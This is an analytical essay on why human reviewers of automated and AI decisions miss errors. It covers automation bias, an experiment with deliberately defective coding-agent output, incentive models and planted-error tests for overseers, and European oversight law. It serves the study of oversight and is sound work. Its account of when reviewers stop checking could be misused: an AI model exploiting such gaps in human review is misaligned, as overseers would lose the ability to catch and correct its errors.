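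Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) came to a similar conclusion in their review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. An organisation therefore can't assume that a warning to be careful, or a second reviewer who sees the same recommendation, will solve the problem. The mammography results suggest that expertise still helps, since the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating when the suggestion was wrong.

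Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Someone who follows a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked without taking it in. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in control rooms, where operators are commonly required to keep a log to make them pay attention, but can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

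### Code that passes its tests

Programmers who use AI agents often have to judge code they did not write and that has already passed some automated tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Some said they had stopped checking closely once a tool had proved reliable. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

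The main experiment had 36 participants, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one visible failure and one silent defect. A visible failure did not pass the supplied checks and included a comment explaining what was wrong, while a silent defect passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

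In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up what each member of a club owed. The silent defect made the function ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total would not be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence would have been a poor guide to which code was still defective, because it averaged only slightly higher for the defects they fixed than for those they missed (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

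Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got towards finding and fixing each defect:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Task contained a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28. They relied on the required checks alone in only six tasks. In 23 others, they did only general checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

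Most of these participants were willing to look but did not look for the right thing. This is partly a failure of recognition, which reminders to pay attention may not fix. But people can also make only a general check to save effort. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more work.

Programming skill appeared to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better. These results fit Bainbridge's view that overseers need to be skilled at the task, but they do not show that using AI makes people lose that skill. One interviewee felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

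Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Finding and fixing a defect takes time, so this doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing gave no reliable sign of whether someone would catch the defect.

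After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted and they more often understood the results, though they were no more likely to do extra checking. Practice may account for some of the improvement. One participant also began to suspect a trap in the questions, which may not happen in ordinary work.

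### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure may make people more careful for a short time, and that a single success may be enough to restore their trust.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from six people. Even if the cases were independent, a result of 1 in 11 would be compatible with a true success rate from almost zero to about 41%. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they describe the result as suggestive rather than conclusive.

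The explanation also fits the overall results poorly. Participants fixed about two in five silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure in a round. If the visible failure made people more alert and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have returned to roughly that level. A fall to 9% would mean they became much less careful than people who had not yet seen the failure. Chance, or something about those six people, seems more likely to account for at least part of the gap.

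The experiment is also a limited test of reliance on a machine that is usually right, because the agent's first solution was wrong in four of the six tasks. Any trust participants had must have come from earlier experience, the passing checks or how plausible the code looked. The experiment also had no comparison group reviewing the same defects in code written by people, so it cannot rule out that some defects were simply hard to find. It shows that people can be confident and active while missing errors in an agent's work, but not how much of this the agent's reputation caused.

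### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people work with machines, objected in 2000 to how others were using the word "complacency", arguing that missing a failure does not show that a person was complacent. People have limited attention, and a machine that seldom fails needs only an occasional check. Even someone who checks at the right intervals will miss a failure that happens in between. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often the person should have checked, then find that they checked less often.

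Merritt and colleagues also point out that if researchers infer complacency only from a missed error, using complacency to explain the miss is circular. Accident records have a similar weakness. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's aviation safety reports in which 77% of the incidents that suggested over-reliance on automation also involved a probable lapse of vigilance. But the reports do not cover all the flights on which pilots checked their instruments just as rarely and nothing went wrong.

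The right amount of checking depends on how often the system fails and how much harm each failure does. Suppose a reviewer has an hour, and each check takes one minute. System A makes one error in 1,000 decisions, while System B makes one in 20. If all errors are equally harmful and equally easy to spot, a minute spent on B will catch 50 times as many errors as a minute spent on A. The reviewer should therefore spend the whole hour on B, and missing every error A makes isn't a sign of complacency. But if each of A's errors does 100 times as much harm as one of B's, a minute spent on A prevents twice as much harm as a minute spent on B, and ignoring A is a serious mistake.

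Parasuraman and Manzey accept part of the objection. According to Merritt and colleagues, they think it may be rational to favour manual tasks over monitoring when an automated aid is very reliable. But people who shift their attention this way can still find errors late or miss them. Someone who designs a safeguard needs to know how many errors will get through, whether or not the reviewer is to blame.

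The objection also applies less to some of the experiments than to others. In the 1993 study, participants with steady automation detected fewer failures than those with changing automation, although both groups had the same other tasks. Better detection was therefore possible, but that alone does not show that it was worth taking attention away from flying. The case against the participants in the 1999 study is stronger, because those who followed a recommendation that accurate instruments contradicted made a mistake by any reasonable standard.

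Reviewers also may not know how often the system fails. Suppose someone has carefully checked 100 outputs and found nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 100 correct outputs cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%. That could be far too high for a system that pays benefits or runs commands on a company's servers.

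The reviewer may also have missed some errors. If they notice only two in five, roughly the share that participants fixed in the coding experiment, the same clean record could occur with a failure rate of about 7%. Someone who has stopped checking learns almost nothing from a clean record, because each unnoticed error looks like another success. A reviewer can therefore check as much as their own experience seems to justify and still check far too little. To find out whether this is happening, an organisation needs an estimate of the failure rate that does not depend on the reviewer's impressions. It could get one by having someone else closely examine a sample of the approved decisions without first seeing the system's verdict.

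## Whether checking pays, and what planted errors can do

Checking a decision takes time and concentration, and the more accurate the automated system, the less often checking changes the result. Even an alert reviewer who knows exactly how often the system fails may conclude that careful reading isn't worth the effort. Shorter shifts would not change that conclusion, but paying the reviewer differently might.

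### The contracting paradox

An employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it can only reward what the reviewer produces. When the AI is nearly always right, careful and careless reviewers produce almost identical work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed for consistent checking therefore rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Even if a firm would get its best results from a person and an AI together, it might find this too expensive. It may then put off adopting the better system, let it run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because that keeps its staff engaged.

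A related idea appeared earlier in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020). Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, which discusses that work, warns that giving an AI too much authority can make people less motivated. For example, drivers can get lazy about checking their mirrors.

People seem to make less effort when the AI is good. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes a study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters who assessed résumés with an AI's help. Those with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker, 75% accurate AI were more alert and critical. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Neither finding shows that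 people were weighing effort against reward, since complacency would have much the same effect.

### A model of the reviewer's choice

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put the problem into mathematics. A reviewer receives an AI's answer to each task and can submit it unread or check it first. The model has four main quantities:

- p is the probability that the AI's answer is wrong.
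- e is the reviewer's effort, from 0 (submitting the answer unread) to 1.
- q(e) is the chance that the reviewer finds and corrects an error if there is one. It rises with effort, though by less and less, and reaches 1 at full effort.
- c(e) is the cost of that effort to the reviewer. Each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

The reviewer never makes a correct answer wrong, so a submitted answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer fails to correct it. Accuracy is therefore 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer can base pay on which answers are right but cannot observe the reviewer's effort, e, and pay cannot be negative. The reviewer chooses e to maximize the expected benefit from pay minus c(e).

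A reviewer can raise accuracy by at most p, the AI's error rate. If the AI errs once in 1,000 tasks, a reviewer who catches every error is only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than one who checks nothing, so pay that depends on accuracy hardly differs between them.

The first theorem assumes that pay rises by the same amount with each correct answer and that the reviewer values every dollar equally. To keep the reviewer's effort above a given level, expected pay per task must be at least C/p, where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on that level. If the error rate falls to a tenth, the minimum pay becomes ten times larger.

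The second theorem covers every pay rule that depends only on which answers are correct and never pays less when more answers are correct. Such rules include spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. Under any of them, expected pay must be at least μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)), where μ(w) is the value the reviewer places on a payment of w. For a reviewer who values money in proportion to its amount, this minimum is C log(1/p). It only triples when p falls from 10% to 0.1%, but it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

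The logarithm comes from adding up small increases in pay. Let w(x) be expected pay at accuracy x, with primes marking rates of change. For a reviewer who values money in proportion to its amount, a little more effort raises expected pay at the rate p·q′(e)·w′(x). This must at least cover the extra cost of that effort, c′(e). As accuracy approaches 1, p approaches 0, so w′(x) must be at least C/(1 − x). Adding up these minimum slopes gives C log(1/(1 − x)).

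### The price of half effort

Suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so that half effort catches half of the AI's errors. The employer pays R for each correct answer. The reviewer's expected gain per task is

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

Its rate of change with effort is pR − e, which is zero when e = pR. Keeping effort at 0.5 therefore requires a reward of R = 0.5/p.

| AI error rate p | Reward R per correct answer | Expected pay per 1,000 tasks | Errors caught | Pay per error caught |
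|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4,750 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49,750 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499,750 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

The units are arbitrary. Half effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per task in every row, but at an error rate of 0.1% the employer pays 500 for it, almost always for an answer the AI had already got right. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar "free-riding effect" in investment work. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which increases what the worker earns beyond the cost of the effort.

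If the employer leaves the reward at 5, the reviewer's effort falls as the AI's error rate falls. At an error rate of 20%, the reviewer makes full effort and catches everything. At 10%, effort drops to 0.5 and 50 errors in every 1,000 tasks get through, so a firm could sensibly prefer the less reliable AI. As the error rate falls further, though, fewer errors get through. At 1% the reviewer catches almost nothing, but only about 9.5 errors get through, and at 0.1% only about one does. Human checking has nearly disappeared by then, which matters mainly if the few remaining errors are very harmful.

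### How firm the result is

The paradox depends on the rule that pay cannot be negative. An employer could instead pay a fixed wage and deduct 500 for each wrong answer. At an error rate of 0.1%, this would also lead the reviewer to put in half effort, and the deductions would average only 0.25 per task. A wage of 0.375 per task would cover the average deduction and compensate the reviewer for the effort. But a single mistake would cost the reviewer the wages from more than 1,300 tasks. Few people would accept those terms, and most employers would be unable to collect the money.

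The second theorem has a less obvious limit. Its proof requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every value of p, but an employer who knows p could tailor the rule to it. Suppose p is 0.1% and the employer pays 824 if all 1,000 answers in a batch are correct, and nothing otherwise. A reviewer who chooses one level of effort for the whole batch again does best with half effort. They earn the prize about 61% of the time, so expected pay is about 0.50 per task instead of 500. As p falls, longer batches can keep the cost per task from growing.

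This scheme would be hard to use. The employer would need to know the right answer to all 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer who realised they had missed an error would have no reason to continue checking. Still, it shows that a pay rule based on accuracy can keep the cost of motivating a reviewer from growing without limit.

Motivating a reviewer also costs less when they can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the AI's overall error rate is 1%, but all the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the tasks. The error rate there is 10%, so a reward of 5 produces half effort. For every 1,000 tasks the AI does, reviewing only that tenth costs 475 and catches five errors. Catching five errors cost 49,750 when they could be anywhere. The saving disappears if the AI also makes errors in the tasks that nobody reviews.

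In other models, people can stop checking abruptly as errors become rarer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, assume that a worker who finds an AI error redoes the task, and that the worker gains from success and loses from failure. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. If even the first moment of checking takes appreciable effort, the worker stops checking entirely once the error rate is low enough. With the paper's illustrative values, and both of the worker's ability parameters set at 0.5, this happens at an error rate of 12.5%. A worker who is better at finding errors keeps checking at lower rates, so a small difference in skill may determine whether someone checks at all.

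Employers may also respond by giving up on careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes satisfactory work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier. A firm then has to pay more for the extra effort, and may replace well-paid jobs that demand care with low-paid jobs that don't, even when the careful work would create more value overall.

### Paying for planted errors

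Yin and colleagues propose separating the reward for checking from the AI's own error rate. The employer picks a small share of tasks, ρ, at random and makes the AI's answer wrong on purpose. The reviewer knows how often this happens but not on which tasks, and earns a bonus b for each planted error they correct. The best level of effort then satisfies

ρ · μ(b) · q′(e) = c′(e)

The AI's error rate p does not appear in this equation. In the earlier example, effort becomes ρb for someone who values money in proportion to its amount. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error (ρ = 0.05) and the bonus b is 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI errs once in 10 tasks or once in 10,000. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task, or 250 per 1,000 tasks, not counting any basic wage or the cost of making the planted errors.

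Catching each real error still costs more as errors become rarer. The bonuses alone come to about 5 per real error caught when the AI's error rate is 10%, and about 530 when it is 0.1%. At the lower rate, the reviewer sees more than 50 planted errors for every real one. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how much harm a real error does.

The employer also has to remove the planted errors that the reviewer misses, which is half of them in this example. That is easy when the work is labelling data for later use. But if the AI issues payments or runs commands, another safeguard has to stop the missed errors before they take effect.

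The model leaves out false alarms as well. A reviewer in the model earns the bonus by supplying the right answer, but many overseers only approve or reject. Such an overseer could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the employer would also have to penalise unnecessary rejections.

Planted errors only encourage care on every task if the reviewer can't pick them out. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes. Altered answers are easy to produce in large numbers but may look artificial, while past mistakes look natural but require the employer to have a stock of them. A reviewer who has partly learned to recognise planted errors will work less on ordinary tasks. If they believe an ordinary task has a 4% chance of containing a planted error, instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can always tell before checking whether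 a task contains a planted error, their effort on ordinary tasks falls to zero.

The scheme performed well when Yin and colleagues tested it on survey and protein data, but their reviewers were computer simulations whose responses to the bonus largely matched the model's assumptions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bonus on 180 people, who classified distorted images with an AI's advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image without accepting the advice. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI had low confidence in its answer.

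The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results. The bonus that applied to every image encouraged people to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy. Reviewers evidently respond to money, but a poorly targeted bonus can make their decisions worse. The experiment did not use planted errors, so it doesn't show how people would respond to them.

### What planted errors do to attention

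Airport security uses planted errors on a large scale. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts a fake image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the system's main purposes are training and monitoring, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training. The system may also help screeners find real weapons, but its wide use does not show that it does.

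Mark Becker and colleagues, who wrote that paper, tested the possibility in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 real displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on their answers to these displays. For about half the students, one block also included 50 "probe" displays, scattered among the real ones. Every probe contained a T, and after the student answered, a red circle showed where it was.

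The students found more of the real Ts in the block with probes, and false alarms stayed very rare. A single burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of them containing a T, worked about as well for the other students. None of them earned a bonus for finding a T, so planted errors can improve detection even without the financial incentive in the economic model. They apparently do this by making targets seem more common, which counters the low-prevalence effect. A further experiment suggested that making targets seem more common mattered more than the feedback.

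But the benefit was narrow. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the real displays but no better at finding the other. When a letter appeared in only a fifth of the probes, the benefit was small.

An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students helps to explain this. Four-fifths of the probes contained one target letter and one-fifth contained the other. Detection across both letters rose from 68% to 76%, but the students did not search more thoroughly. When there was no target, they looked at about as many of the 24 items as before (16.8, compared with 16.5). Early in each search, they looked more often at shapes that resembled the letter in most of the probes. A programmer who often saw planted arithmetic errors might similarly learn to look at the arithmetic first, and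 be no more likely to notice a missing security check.

The experiments also used more planted targets than most organisations would tolerate. They made up one in six displays in the first experiment and one in four in the second. Real targets were far more common than errors are in a very reliable system, but the eye-tracked students still missed about a quarter of them.

### Planted cancers or a second reader

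Planted errors leave reviewers less time for real cases. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked whether breast screening would benefit from moving some time from real cases to planted ones. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe considered having only one radiologist do the first reading of each mammogram and using the time saved for extra images that always contained a tumour, with feedback after each one.

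Chen and Howe tested planted images on volunteers, who searched for a faint T in a noisy picture and, in a second experiment, for a fuzzy disc that stood in for a tumour. The target appeared in 4% of the real images, and the planted images raised this to 44% of all the images the first readers saw. Chen and Howe told the volunteers about the planted images in advance, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

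In the first experiment, the readers with planted targets probably found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. The odds were about 11 to 1 that they had become more willing to report a target, but only about 3 to 1 that they had become better at telling targets from other marks. In the second experiment, hits and false alarms both rose, and readers were about equally good at telling targets from other marks under the two methods. Chen and Howe had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

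The study compared planted targets with a second reader, not with a single unaided reader, so the planted targets may still have had an effect. But the planted images took up more time than the design intended. In the first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, none of them radiologists, so the study can't rule out a modest advantage for either method.

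Other researchers have had better results with professionals. Chen and Howe report that short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback, made baggage screeners and specialists who read cervical smears better at distinguishing targets from other items and more willing to report them. The effect fades within a few dozen images, so an organisation would have to keep repeating the bursts.

### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

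An employer can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. Chen and Howe describe an experiment with simulated luggage in which a water bottle, which people also had to report, appeared in 44% of the displays. The frequent bottle did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Frequent targets helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare one, such as when people were looking for any kind of tool.

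Reusing an AI's past mistakes as planted errors doesn't solve this problem, because those are only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and a new version of the AI may make different ones. If planted errors draw reviewers' attention towards familiar mistakes, as the eye-tracking results suggest, reviewers could score better on tests without getting better at finding the unfamiliar mistakes that do the most harm.

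Planted errors are still useful for measuring a reviewer's miss rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, an organisation would have to examine about 50,000 decisions to find 50 real errors, whereas it can plant 50 in a few weeks. If the reviewer catches 25 of them, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 36% and 64%. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of error, but it could show that a reviewer has stopped reading altogether. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents to test the people who oversee them.

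### Reviewers who care about the work

Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers care only about their pay and the effort they make, but many don't behave that way. In the coding experiment, for example, participants usually checked more than they had to. Fahn and colleagues allow for this by assuming that workers make some minimal effort without extra incentive, perhaps because they are intrinsically motivated.

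Whether such motivation solves the problem depends on how much the reviewer minds letting an error reach someone. Suppose they mind it as much as losing h units of pay. In the earlier example, effort becomes p(R + h). This concern gives the reviewer a reason to check at no cost to the employer, but that reason also weakens as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer with no reward for accuracy would make half effort only if h were 500. A doctor might care that much about missing a cancer, but someone who labels pictures of furniture probably wouldn't care that much about a mislabeled chair.

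Suppose instead that the reviewer takes satisfaction in doing the job properly, whether or not there are errors to find. If that satisfaction is worth v for each unit of effort, effort becomes v + pR, which never falls below v however accurate the AI becomes. Professional pride could therefore sustain effort as a planted-error bonus would, but an employer can't count on it lasting. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which working with AI often improved people's performance but could reduce their intrinsic motivation.

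The model allows for reviewers who don't try hard enough, but it assumes that full effort finds every error. The right payment can therefore always buy accuracy. Yet the radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic than in the test already had strong professional reasons to find them. More pay might have made the participants in the coding experiment check for longer, but they still would not have known what to check.

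## Human review of automated decisions in law and public institutions

Many people who check automated decisions do so because a law requires it. European law in particular relies on human reviewers to protect people from a machine's mistakes. Officials and company doctors have done this kind of review for years, with mixed results.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

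The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because an organisation could have a clerk sign every decision and claim that none is solely automated. European data protection authorities wrote in guidelines finalised in 2018 that organisations cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, likewise equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses much the same definition.

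In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to credit scores. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the lender might be unable to explain the score to the woman, and the agency would have no duty to.

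After this ruling, an organisation cannot rely on its staff's formal power to disagree with a score if they hardly ever use it. But the ruling does not specify how much reliance on a score is too much, and the rate of agreement cannot settle this. Loan officers who follow a score 99 times in 100 might be copying it, or might be checking each case carefully and finding the score nearly always right.

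EDPS suggests that, as a precaution, organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is deciding on its own and oversee it effectively. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates a person's credit. Under Article 14 of the Act, companies that develop such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although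 the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The organisation using a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. But awareness may not help much, because training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in the experiments described earlier. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

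Because Article 14 refers to natural persons, an organisation could not satisfy it by using an AI monitor in place of a human overseer of a high-risk system, although the monitor could help that overseer.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before they were due to begin. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, even if technical standards are late. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities have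 a separate rule. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Omnibus kept the requirement for competent overseers. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laws like these rest on an assumption that policymakers have not examined. He surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others let an agency use an algorithm as long as an official is free to depart from it. The most demanding require the official's involvement to be "meaningful", which can mean that the official must understand the system and have the power to overrule it.

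All of these policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. Green's argument rests on evidence suggesting that they cannot. An agency can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion to overrule an algorithm helps only if officials use it when the algorithm is wrong, and understanding how the algorithm works may not help them recognize those cases.

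*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises studies of American judges who received scores estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Researchers found that the scores had either no effect on the number of people in jail or a much smaller one than the sharp, lasting fall supporters had expected. This was largely because judges varied so much in whether they followed the scores. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In a study of Facebook's News Feed, explanations helped people understand how the algorithm worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

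Green then argues that ineffective oversight can do harm, because having a reviewer makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to consider a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its workings secret, partly because the score had not determined the sentence. Such discretion is reassuring only if judges can recognise a bad score and give it less weight. Green adds that nominal oversight lets agencies and algorithm vendors avoid accountability, because the official who was supposed to prevent a failure can be blamed for it.

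The argument depends on what an agency would do without a human reviewer. If it would reject a dubious algorithm, requiring review could make matters worse by giving the agency an excuse to use it. If it would use the algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten prevents some harm, provided the agency does not skip better safeguards because it has a reviewer. Green's survey of policies cannot show which case is more common.

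Green's premise about human ability also goes further than some of the evidence for it. A reviewer may fail because the task is beyond human ability, or because the organisation has provided no time, information or authority. Green himself pointed out that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025), a problem that an agency could fix at a cost.

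### Officials and doctors who rarely disagreed

A formal right to disagree with an algorithm can have little effect in practice, as in Poland's profiling of the unemployed, described earlier. The algorithm's category determined what help a job seeker could receive. Employment office staff could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

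A low rate of disagreement limits how many errors staff could have corrected, although it does not by itself prove that they were careless. If the algorithm put 10% of people in the wrong category, staff corrected fewer than one error in ten, even if every change they made was right. They could have corrected most of the errors only if the algorithm was wrong less than about 2% of the time, which seems unlikely for a system that relied partly on a standard questionnaire. Together with the heavy workloads and pressure from managers that EDPS describes, the low rate of disagreement suggests that many errors went uncorrected.

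The evidence from Durham, in England, is less clear. In 2017 the local police began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and treats this as a classic case of automation bias. EDPS also mentions "quasi-automation", a term Ben Wagner used in 2019 for human decisions of this kind. But without knowing how often officers followed wrong ratings, it is hard to distinguish automation bias from reasonable use of a helpful tool.

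Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system that automatically flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

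At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. No doctor can read a patient's records that fast, so the speed alone would explain missed mistakes, without any appeal to the experiments on rare errors and misplaced trust. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost items and could not deny anyone care because patients had already received the treatment. That may reduce the harm of a wrong rejection, although a patient could still be left with the bill. The case shows that a company can meet a requirement for medical review on paper with almost no reviewing, but not how many errors the doctors would have found if they had read the records.

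Even reviewers who sometimes disagree with a system may let many of its errors through. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six trials in which London's Metropolitan Police scanned crowds with facial recognition. Their 2019 report covers 42 matches the system made between people in the crowd and a watchlist. Officers judged 16 matches not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Errors were common in these trials, so rarity cannot explain why officers accepted so many. Officers also had to act quickly, before the person walked away.

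### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

A technical fault in a risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which used government records to rate the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a high enough risk that a child would later be removed from home, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

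The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. For example, a database query sometimes returned zero when a family did have a relevant history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 calls, including some from before the tool was introduced, but excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate.

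| Calls after the tool was introduced | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

The screeners did pay attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after its introduction, but their choice of calls changed. With the tool, they investigated 71% of the calls that should have received the mandatory label, up from 58%.

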